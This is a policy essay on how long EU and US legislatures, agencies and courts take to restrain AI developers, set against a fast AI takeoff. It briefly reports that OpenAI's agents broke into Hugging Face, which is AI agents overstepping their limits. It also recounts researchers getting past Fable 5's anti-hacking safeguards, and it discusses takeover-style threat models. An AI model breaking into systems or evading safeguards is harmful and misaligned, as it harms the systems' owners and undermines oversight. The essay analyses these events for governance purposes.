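The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, each had to settle a position and then negotiate a common text. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission had hardly considered. They reached a deal in December 2023. The EU published the act in July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August, more than three years after the proposal.

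Companies had to do little at that point, because the duties apply in stages, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. Developers of general-purpose models had until August 2025 to comply. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a package of changes (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and the Commission wanted to tie the start date to when the standards would be. In a May 2026 compromise, Parliament and the Council set fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

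The EU published the result, Regulation 2026/1744, on 24 July. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes this as the last minute, because the old deadline was nine days away. The regulation postponed the main high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI that serves as a safety component in other products by a year, to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" and did not fix the act's real problems.

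The postponement did not cancel any duty already in force, including those on developers of general-purpose models. The same regulation also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The EU needed eight months for a regulation that mainly changed some dates, even though the deadline was known well in advance. The same institutions would probably need at least as long to write a new set of duties for a new kind of AI.

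| Law | First proposed | Signed or published | Duties apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 | 23 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months, or 23 from SB 1047 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | July 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
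| EU AI Act, main high-risk duties | April 2021 | July 2024 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU postponement | November 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 | 8 months |

### From statute to regulation

A US statute often leaves the details to an agency, which then has to go through rulemaking. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets out the steps. Agency staff study the problem and write a proposal. If the rule is significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the proposal and shares it with other agencies. The agency then publishes the proposal and invites public comments. It answers the comments, revises the text, sends it back to OIRA and publishes the final rule.

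Even then, the rule usually can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication, or 60 for a major rule, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a newer report with the same main title. A major rule is roughly one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year. An AI rule that seriously slowed a leading developer would almost certainly qualify as major.

| Step | Time | What sets it |
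|---|---|---|
| Studying the problem and writing a proposal | months to many years | staff, priorities and politics |
| White House review of the proposal | generally up to 90 days | presidential order |
| Public comment | usually 30 to 60 days | a statute requires comment but sets no length; a presidential order recommends 60 days |
| Answering comments and revising | months to years | staff, priorities and politics |
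| White House review of the final rule | generally up to 90 days | presidential order |
| Wait after publication | 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | statute |

For a major rule, the comment period and the wait after publication take about four months. If OIRA also takes its full 90 days for each of its two reviews, the total is ten months. Any time beyond that is spent working on the rule, waiting for someone to work on it, or disagreeing about it. OIRA can also take longer than 90 days. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentions a worker-safety rule that spent three years there.

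### Why the measurements disagree

Estimates of how long rulemaking takes differ by a factor of more than three.

| Study | Rules | Clock starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO (2009) | 16 significant rules, 2006–2008 | when the agency thinks it began work | average of about 4 years |
| Cato Institute | 361 economically significant rules, 2005–2014 | first notice in the government's public list of planned rules | median of 401 days |
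| Public Citizen | economically significant rules, from over 20 years of data | uses the same public list | average of 2.4 years |

Part of the difference depends on when the measurement starts. GAO asked agencies when they had begun each rule, and for most of the 16 rules, the work before the proposal took at least as long as the work after it. Measured from the published proposal instead, the longest case falls from more than 13 years to nearly 5, and the shortest from about a year to half a year. Even the longer figures exclude some early work, since officials told GAO that staff sometimes worked on an issue for years before the rulemaking formally began.

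Estimates also depend on the choice of average, because a few very slow rules can raise the mean well above the median. If five rules take 1, 1, 1, 2 and 10 years, the median is 1 year and the mean is 3. Real rules follow a somewhat similar pattern. In the Cato Institute's sample, 46% took less than a year and 11% took more than five. The Cato article, which argues that agencies regulate too easily, uses the median. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), from Public Citizen, a consumer group that thinks agencies regulate too slowly, uses the mean. Each average suits the politics of the group that chose it, and both figures may well be correct.

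The average also depends on which agencies are sampled. GAO sampled four rules from each of four agencies. Those from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, took just over a year on average, and those from the Food and Drug Administration took seven years. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all rules. The Cato sample includes many rules from the agency that runs Medicare, which has to update its payment rates every year and typically finishes a rule in just over a year. The government's air-pollution office typically takes two and a half years.

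An AI rule would probably resemble a rule that industry fights more than a Medicare payment update. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangers at work, is the extreme example. Public Citizen found that OSHA's economically significant rules took 12.5 years on average, and that its rule on silica dust, which damages workers' lungs, took more than 19 years and spanned three presidential administrations.

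The process also seems to have slowed towards the end of the period these studies cover. Economically significant rules finished in 2015 took an average of 3.4 years, while those finished in the first half of 2016 took 3.8 years. Some of this may reflect an outgoing administration finishing old projects, since completing a ten-year-old rule raises that year's average. GAO notes that rulemaking has picked up in the last months of administrations when the other party is about to take over the White House. The new administration then usually asks agencies to delay the latest rules.

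Rules may now take longer, because a 2025 executive order brought most independent agencies under White House review. These include the SEC, which had been exempt from that review and whose rules were the fastest in GAO's sample.

A president who wants a rule can still get it much sooner. Congress passed two large laws in 2010, one on banking and one on health insurance, and the Cato Institute reports that agencies had finished 61 major rules under them by the end of 2012, which is very fast by normal standards. But some of those rules came more than two years after the statute, even with a president pushing for them, and the median of 401 days is longer than a fast takeoff. An AI rule that needed a new statute would have to wait for Congress to pass the statute and then for an agency to write the rule.

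### Statutes passed in days

Congress can go much faster in an emergency. Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933, when banks were failing, and two days later he closed every bank in the country. On 9 March the House passed the Emergency Banking Act after about forty minutes of debate, although most members had not seen a copy. The Senate passed it that evening and Roosevelt signed it the same night. Banks began to reopen on 13 March.

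The CARES Act, which provided about $2 trillion in relief during the COVID-19 pandemic, took slightly longer, at eight days from first version to signature. Senate Majority Leader Mitch McConnell introduced the first version on 19 March 2020. Senators and the Treasury negotiated for several days, the Senate passed the result 96 to 0 on 25 March, and the House passed it and the president signed it on 27 March. To save time, senators put the text into an old tax bill that the House had already passed. But the government had declared a public health emergency on 31 January, so eight weeks is a fairer measure than eight days of how long the country took to respond by statute.

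Congress took about two weeks to pass the 2008 bank bailout. The House rejected it on 29 September, share prices fell sharply that afternoon, and the House passed a revised version on 3 October.

Several things made this speed possible. Everybody could see the emergency. Party leaders agreed to waive their chambers' usual waits, and officials had some of the text ready. Holdovers from the previous administration had worked on emergency banking measures before Roosevelt arrived. The main businesses affected also wanted the laws, because banks wanted to reopen and employers wanted loans.

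A law to restrain a leading AI developer would have fewer of these advantages. It would take something away from rich companies, at least some of which would fight it, and the public would not see a takeoff inside a data centre as it saw banks close. A visible disaster could change the politics quickly, but only if it were large. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act in late November. Emergency statutes therefore probably make Congress look faster than it would be in a takeoff.

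### Rules without prior comment

Agencies can act faster by skipping the proposal and comment period if they find "good cause", which means that the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency typically issues an interim final rule and asks for comments afterwards. If it has good cause, it can also drop the 30-day or 60-day wait before a rule takes effect, so that the rule applies immediately.

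Agencies published 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, 128 of them without a prior proposal, according to GAO's 2026 report. Of these, 116 were interim final rules, and agencies cited good cause for 82. In most years, agencies published between two and ten major rules without a prior proposal, but they published 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. They issued 55 such rules in response to COVID-19.

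Congress created some of this speed itself. The CARES Act required the Small Business Administration to issue rules for a new loan programme within 15 days and without the usual notice. The agency issued the first one six days after the president signed the act. By the end of 2021 it had issued 30 interim rules for the programme, 14 of which skipped notice on Congress's authority alone, without claiming good cause. Congress can therefore make rulemaking very short by including such provisions in a statute.

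Agencies publish less analysis with rules they issue quickly. Only a third of the interim rules that offered relief from COVID-19 included information on their economic effects, compared with 93% of the interim rules from before the pandemic. Agencies asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules but never followed 64 of those with another final rule, so the emergency text often stayed in place.

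An agency that skips public comment still needs power from Congress to make the rule, and it must publish its reasons, which companies can challenge in court. Many of the pandemic rules provided loans, grants or exemptions, which companies had little reason to challenge. An interim rule that stopped a developer from training its next AI model would face a lawsuit within days.

Since 2025 the White House has also encouraged agencies to use the good cause exception to repeal regulations. A presidential memorandum in April 2025 directed them to finalise some repeals without first taking public comment where the exception allows it, and guidance in October emphasised faster review of deregulation. GAO says it is too early to know the long-term effect. For now, an agency may find it easier to use the fast route to remove a rule on AI than to add one.

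### What AI-assisted drafting could shorten

AI models can write a plausible bill or regulation in minutes, and they could help most with the parts of rulemaking that depend on staff time. Officials told GAO in the 2009 review that agencies set some rules aside while staff work on other things. With AI assistants, the same economists and lawyers could work on more rules at once, produce a first cost-benefit analysis in days, and sort comments as they arrive. One of the interim rules in the 2026 review drew more than 120,000 comments, which would take a team of people months to read.

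Even if AI reduced all of this work to nothing, a major rule would still need about four months for comments and the wait after publication, plus OIRA's review time. The whole process could fit inside a nine-month takeoff if OIRA was quick, but it would take ten months if OIRA used its full 90 days for both reviews. Congress or the president could shorten these waits, but better software alone would not. OIRA's staff could use AI too, though reading time is rarely what makes a review last three years.

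AI would also help opponents of a rule. Agencies have to address significant comments, because a court may strike down a rule if they ignore one. Companies now pay experts to write long technical objections. With AI, a company could submit fifty cheaply, and the agency would have to work out which had merit.

Drafting takes up a small part of the time needed to pass a statute. Obernolte and Trahan went from a 269-page draft to a separate bill in seven weeks, and the House then went four months without voting on it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he disagreed with it. AI might help negotiators find wording that both sides can accept, or help legislators check what is in a long bill before a rushed vote, but it can't make a committee chair schedule a vote. Legislators might also be wary of relying on AI for this legislation, since the best models come from the companies it would regulate.

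The biggest gain might come from drafting bills before an emergency. Officials in 1933 had some emergency measures ready but could not prepare for everything. Using AI, a committee's staff could keep bills ready for dozens of possible AI emergencies and revise them every month as models changed. Members would still have to read the bills and agree on which emergency they faced.

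## How long courts take

A judge can block a government order within a day of receiving a lawsuit, but deciding whether the order was lawful can take years. The delay can favour either side. If the government has restricted an AI developer, the developer sues to lift the restriction. If no rule binds the developer, a state or an injured company sues to stop it, and the developer can usually carry on until a judge rules.

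### The stages of a case

Most federal lawsuits start in a district court, the trial court. A party that can't wait for the end of the case can ask for one of two interim orders. A temporary restraining order keeps things as they are for a short time, and a judge can grant one the same day. In an extreme case, the judge can grant it before the other side has answered, but then it lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends, so the judge hears both sides first.

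| Stage | Rough time | What the court decides |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | hours to days | whether to freeze things until a hearing |
| Preliminary injunction | weeks to a few months | whether to block an action during the case |
| Judgment without a trial | several months to two years | who wins, if the important facts are not in dispute |
| Judgment after a trial | about three years | who wins, if they are |
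| Appeal | most of a year | whether the lower court made a legal error |
| Supreme Court | about another year | the final answer, if the justices take the case |

The justices take only about one case in a hundred, so the appeal is normally the end.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* sets out the test for a preliminary injunction, which comes from a 2008 Supreme Court case about Navy sonar. The party asking for the injunction must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. If the government is the defendant, judges treat the last two requirements as one. The test for a permanent injunction, which comes at the end of a case, is similar, but the party must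 have won the case and must also show that money would not make up for the injury.

Irreparable harm is harm that a later judgment could not put right. Lost money usually doesn't count, because whoever loses the case can pay it back. But a company that loses business because of an unlawful federal order often can't recover the money, so courts may treat that loss as irreparable. This part of the test is therefore easier to meet for a developer suing the federal government than for one company suing another.

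Courts have occasionally taken a case through every stage very quickly. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. In 1971 the government asked a court to stop the *New York Times* publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused 15 days later. In both cases everyone knew what had happened, and the two sides argued about whether the law allowed it. A case about what an unreleased AI model can do would probably involve a long dispute about the facts.

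### What the courts' own figures show

Civil cases that reached trial in the year to March 2025 took a median of 33.1 months from filing to trial, according to U.S. Courts' *National Judicial Caseload Profile*, up from 28.6 months five years earlier.

The median for all civil cases, however they ended, was 23.9 months, up from between 7.8 and 12 months in each of the previous five years. That figure is misleading because the courts were evidently closing a large batch of old cases, which pulled the median up. The number of pending cases more than three years old fell from about 255,000 to 124,000 that year. The backlog has since stopped shrinking. U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* for the year to June 2026 shows 125,478 civil cases more than three years old, 26% of the total.

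Most civil cases end without a trial. In 2024, district courts in the Third Circuit (mainly Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware) closed 18,780 civil cases, according to U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated*. Only 155 ended at trial, after a median of 31.5 months. Another 3,866 ended without any court action, after a median of 3.3 months. An overall median of eight or nine months therefore mostly reflects cases that were settled or dropped.

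How long a case takes also varies by location. Cases that ended at trial took a median of 13.4 months in eastern Pennsylvania and 44.1 months in neighboring New Jersey. In *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*, Tata (2026) ranks southern Florida's federal trial court as the fastest of 2025, at 16.4 months, which is still longer than a fast takeoff.

A company challenging a federal order rarely needs a trial, because the judge can usually decide from the documents officials relied on. The trial figures are a better guide to how long lawsuits against a developer take, because the two sides may disagree about what the developer did, what it knew and what harm resulted.

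### Anthropic against the Department of War

Two lawsuits that Anthropic filed in March 2026 are the best recent evidence of how fast courts can deal with a government order against an AI developer. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The contract terms prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to remove those limits, and Anthropic refused. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

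At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Eight agencies besides the department cut Anthropic off, most of them within hours, according to the San Francisco court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

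On 4 March Anthropic received two letters designating it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Each letter cited a different statute. Challenges under one of the statutes, passed in 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), so Anthropic had to sue there as well as in an ordinary district court in San Francisco. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* gives the dates for the San Francisco case, and its *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives those for the Washington case.

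| Date in 2026 | Days since the president's order | Court | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 10 | both | Anthropic sues |
| 26 March | 27 | San Francisco | judge grants a preliminary injunction but puts it on hold for a week |
| 2 April | 34 | San Francisco | the week ends and the government appeals |
| 8 April | 40 | Washington | judges refuse to suspend the designation but speed up the case |
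| 19 May | 81 | Washington | judges hear argument |
| 27 August | 181 | San Francisco | judge rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | 210 | Washington | judges rule for the government, 2 to 1 |
| 13 October | 228 | Washington | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Anthropic asked for a temporary restraining order. Judge Rita Lin met the lawyers by video the next day and decided to treat the request as one for a preliminary injunction, to give the government time to respond and herself more evidence. The government responded on 17 March, Anthropic replied on 20 March, and Lin held a hearing on 24 March. She allowed another day for evidence and ruled on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. That is quick for a preliminary injunction, but Anthropic had sued ten days after the government issued its orders, and the injunction was on hold for seven days after the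 ruling. The government appealed without asking for an emergency suspension, so the injunction took effect when the hold ended. By then the orders had been in force for about five weeks.

Within days of the orders, deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled, and some customers had ended their contracts. The injunction could not undo that harm. Lin's separate *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) also left the department free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers, as long as it did so lawfully.

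In Washington, Anthropic never got interim relief. It asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. A suspension requires much the same showing as an injunction. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The judges did not want to interfere with how the military bought AI during a war, and they refused the request without deciding who was likely to win.

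The judges agreed to hurry, but a final ruling still took another five and a half months. After the May hearing they asked both sides for more written argument, then joined a second petition from Anthropic to the first, which required another round of briefs. The last brief arrived on 3 August, and the judges published their opinion 53 days later. AI could help lawyers write briefs faster, but it would not have shortened those 53 days much unless the judges were willing to use it too.

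### Two courts, two answers

Lin found in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the government had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government asked her to delay her final order for another seven days. She refused because it had been obeying the preliminary injunction for five months and had not identified any harm from doing so.

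Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. The majority thought the department had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered suppliers that might secretly tamper with a product, such as those tied to hostile states, and not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

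The different statutes explain part of this split, but the two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin has blocked the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The department can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

Nine months after the president's post, neither case is over. The government's appeal in the San Francisco case has been on hold since April until the Washington case finishes. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full D.C. Circuit to take the Washington case, which would mean more briefs and probably another hearing.

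A win might not help Anthropic much by then. The department's chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to move the rest by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Even if the full court cancels the designation, the department could stay with its new suppliers.

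In a nine-month takeoff, a developer on the San Francisco timetable would get an injunction early in the second month and a judgment after six months. On the Washington timetable, the order would stay in force for seven months, and the government would then win. An order to a developer can therefore have considerable effect before a court stops it, particularly if the government can cite national security.

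Anthropic also had unusually good evidence. The president and Hegseth had attacked its rhetoric and ideology in the same posts that announced the ban, and the government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. A judge would find it harder to block an order that officials had explained calmly, limited to a specific danger and discussed with the company first. Those steps take time, so an agency in a hurry has to choose between issuing an order quickly and issuing one likely to survive a challenge.

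### Cases that outlast their market

Large antitrust cases against technology companies can take courts years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook, now called Meta, in December 2020, arguing that it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly on social networking among friends and family. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in 2021, let a revised one proceed in 2022 and held a trial in the spring of 2025. He ruled for Meta that November, almost five years after the FTC sued.

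By then people were spending much of their time on Facebook and Instagram watching videos from strangers, as they did on TikTok. Boasberg had not mentioned TikTok in his first two opinions, but in the last one he treated it as Meta's fiercest rival. The FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the ruling rather than in 2020, and it failed. Boasberg wrote that the landscape of five years earlier "has changed markedly".

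The Justice Department did better against Google, but that case also took nearly five years. It sued in October 2020 over the payments Google made to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and chose the remedies in September 2025. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two years into the case, and Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". He banned exclusive deals but let Google keep paying for default placement, partly because AI companies now had the money and technology to compete with Google. Both sides appealed.

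Judges have long known about this problem. In 2001, the D.C. Circuit ruled on Microsoft's treatment of the Netscape browser, which had by then lost most of its users. The court remarked in its ruling that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

Antitrust cases are slower than most because a court has to define a company's market before deciding whether the company dominates it. A lawsuit about whether a developer broke a specific safety duty could be much simpler. But even at the ordinary pace of technology, TikTok and ChatGPT changed the markets in these antitrust cases before the courts had finished. At three times the recent pace, five years of AI progress would take 20 months, much less than the median wait for a federal trial.

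### Suing a developer

These times don't include the period before filing, when a plaintiff who wants to restrain a developer has to notice the harm and build a case. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). California took about four months from harm to filing, while Anthropic took ten days. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but a plausible reason for the difference is that Anthropic knew at once what the government had done to it, whereas a state has to find out what happened inside somebody else's company and which law it might have broken. A federal case filed on the same day as California's would reach trial in August 2029 if it took the median time.

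A preliminary injunction could come much sooner, but the test is harder to meet for a plaintiff suing a developer. An injunction prevents future harm, so proof of past harm would not be enough. If the danger came from internal use, most of the evidence would be on the developer's computers. Judges can order a company to hand over documents quickly, but the plaintiff has to know enough to ask for the right ones. The judge would then have to weigh a disputed risk to the public against the obvious harm to the company of halting its research. A serious accident would make that decision easier, but by then an injunction might be too late.

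The plaintiff normally has to post a bond as well, to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. Lin set Anthropic's bond at $100. A judge who stopped a leading developer from training models for three months might require a far larger bond than a private plaintiff could pay. The federal government does not have to post a bond, which is one reason it would be a better plaintiff than a charity or a rival company.

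If the judge refuses an injunction, the developer can finish what it was doing. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and asked for an injunction to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. A judge refused in March 2025 but offered an early trial. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, before the trial began. A court can sometimes order a company to reverse such a change because it consists mostly of contracts and share certificates. A software intelligence explosion would be much harder to reverse. The developer could delete a model, but its researchers would still know how they had built it, and the model might already have helped design its successor.

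A judge could still award damages after the takeoff, if the developer still obeyed court orders. The prospect of paying damages might make a developer more careful beforehand, but it would have less effect on one that expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage before the trial.

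## Government orders that take effect within hours

Congress has already given the executive branch some powers that it can use to restrain an AI developer within hours, without a new statute or rulemaking. The Commerce Department used one of them on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic took its two best models offline the same evening.

### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes a rule that lists a product, and every company then needs a licence to send that product to certain countries. An is-informed letter is quicker because it goes to only one company. BIS uses the letter, usually signed by a senior official, to inform the company that it needs a licence for a named item, and the requirement applies at once. The regulations also let BIS give notice orally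 if it follows up in writing within two working days.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS uses these letters to avoid the delay of taking public comment. The 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's public comment requirement and its provisions on court review. A company that wants to fight a letter must therefore argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that BIS reasoned badly.

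A licence requirement is not formally a ban, because the company can apply for a licence. But the company can't export while it waits, and the government can take up to 90 days to decide.

A company that exports without a licence faces a civil penalty of more than $370,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. Deliberate violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million each and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, the number of violations could grow quickly.

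Before 2026, BIS's AI-related letters mainly controlled chips. In August 2022 it told Nvidia to stop selling its best AI chips to China without a licence, and about six weeks later it published a general rule. It sent Nvidia another letter in 2025. BIS first used a letter to control access to an AI model in June 2026.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners working on cyberdefence.

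Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and about 24 hours of scrambling followed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then signed the letter to Anthropic himself.

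| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic takes both models offline that evening |
| 18 June | four members of the House ask Lutnick for his evidence and legal basis |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
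| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 public again |

Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could give either model to any "foreign person", whether abroad or inside the United States. Anthropic could legally have kept serving American customers, but it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The law firms HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane both report that it had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic therefore cut off all users.

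The models were shut down about three days after their release. The government took most of that time to notice the problem and roughly one day to decide what to do. By comparison, even the CARES Act took Congress eight days. However, the government noticed the problem so quickly because Fable 5 was on public sale, which allowed researchers at another company to test it.

The government considered the bypass dangerous. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration wanted the model locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

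In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that Lutnick had given no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a release, but it wanted Congress to create that power by statute, with a transparent and fair process.

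Anthropic later tested several older models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If that is correct, the report was weak evidence that Fable 5 posed a new danger. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government has not published its technical evidence. A bypass that exposes minor flaws in one test might also expose worse ones in another, which could justify a short pause to check.

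The two sides settled the dispute without a court ruling. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models. If Anthropic had sued on the day of Lutnick's letter and won an injunction in 17 days, as it did in March, the injunction would have come on 29 June, one day before he lifted the controls.

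### A voluntary review or a licence

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of powerful new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

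Officials finished the framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. They presented it to leading companies at the White House on 4 August but let no one photograph or scan it, so those companies are relying partly on memory, Axios reported in September. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed what outsiders did not know about it.

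The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the letter, the order and the framework together amount to licensing. Its best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch on about 8 July. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline after the competitor reportedly turned down a request. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement "de facto licensing".

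The order does not ban mandatory licensing. One section says that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for that language, and Sacks helped keep the review voluntary and limit it to 30 days, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). A separate clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. Lutnick relied on those powers, so his letter did not violate the order, and the order would not stop him from sending another.

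A US developer can still legally release a model without permission, but the critics seem right that the leading companies now need the government's agreement in practice for some releases, at least while they believe it would use export controls against them. A licensing statute would normally also specify what companies have to show, how long officials have to decide and where companies can appeal.

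### Defense production and emergency economic powers

Presidents can also act within days under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure the military got supplies. The act lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them ahead of other work. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, and demand information from industry. President Trump invoked the act on 27 March 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors, and the company had a contract 12 days later.

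In 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, using the Defense Production Act's power to demand information. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the company's limits on military use.

The act is much better suited to making a company produce something than to making it stop. A president might get around this by claiming a developer's data centres for government work, which would leave fewer chips for the developer's own research. Nobody has tested whether a court would allow that. The criminal penalty for disobeying an order under the act is at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, so a developer that expected a decisive strategic advantage might worry more about losing its government contracts. Most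 of the act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 has stronger penalties. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the government can immediately freeze property or block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It could use this power to cut a developer off from foreign customers or investors. The government would find it much harder to stop an American company from running its own model in its own building with American staff.

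Congress has also barred the government from using the 1977 act to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, and AI outputs might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the act an even weaker legal basis for controlling Anthropic's models than the export rules. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs Trump imposed under the act, which suggests that the justices would look closely at another ambitious use of it.

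A president could try to seize a developer's data centres, but the Supreme Court rejected Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 because no statute allowed it. None of these powers clearly lets the government order an American developer to stop doing research in the United States.

### Internal use

The June letter restricted who could access two models, so it covered only part of the internal use that would drive a takeoff.

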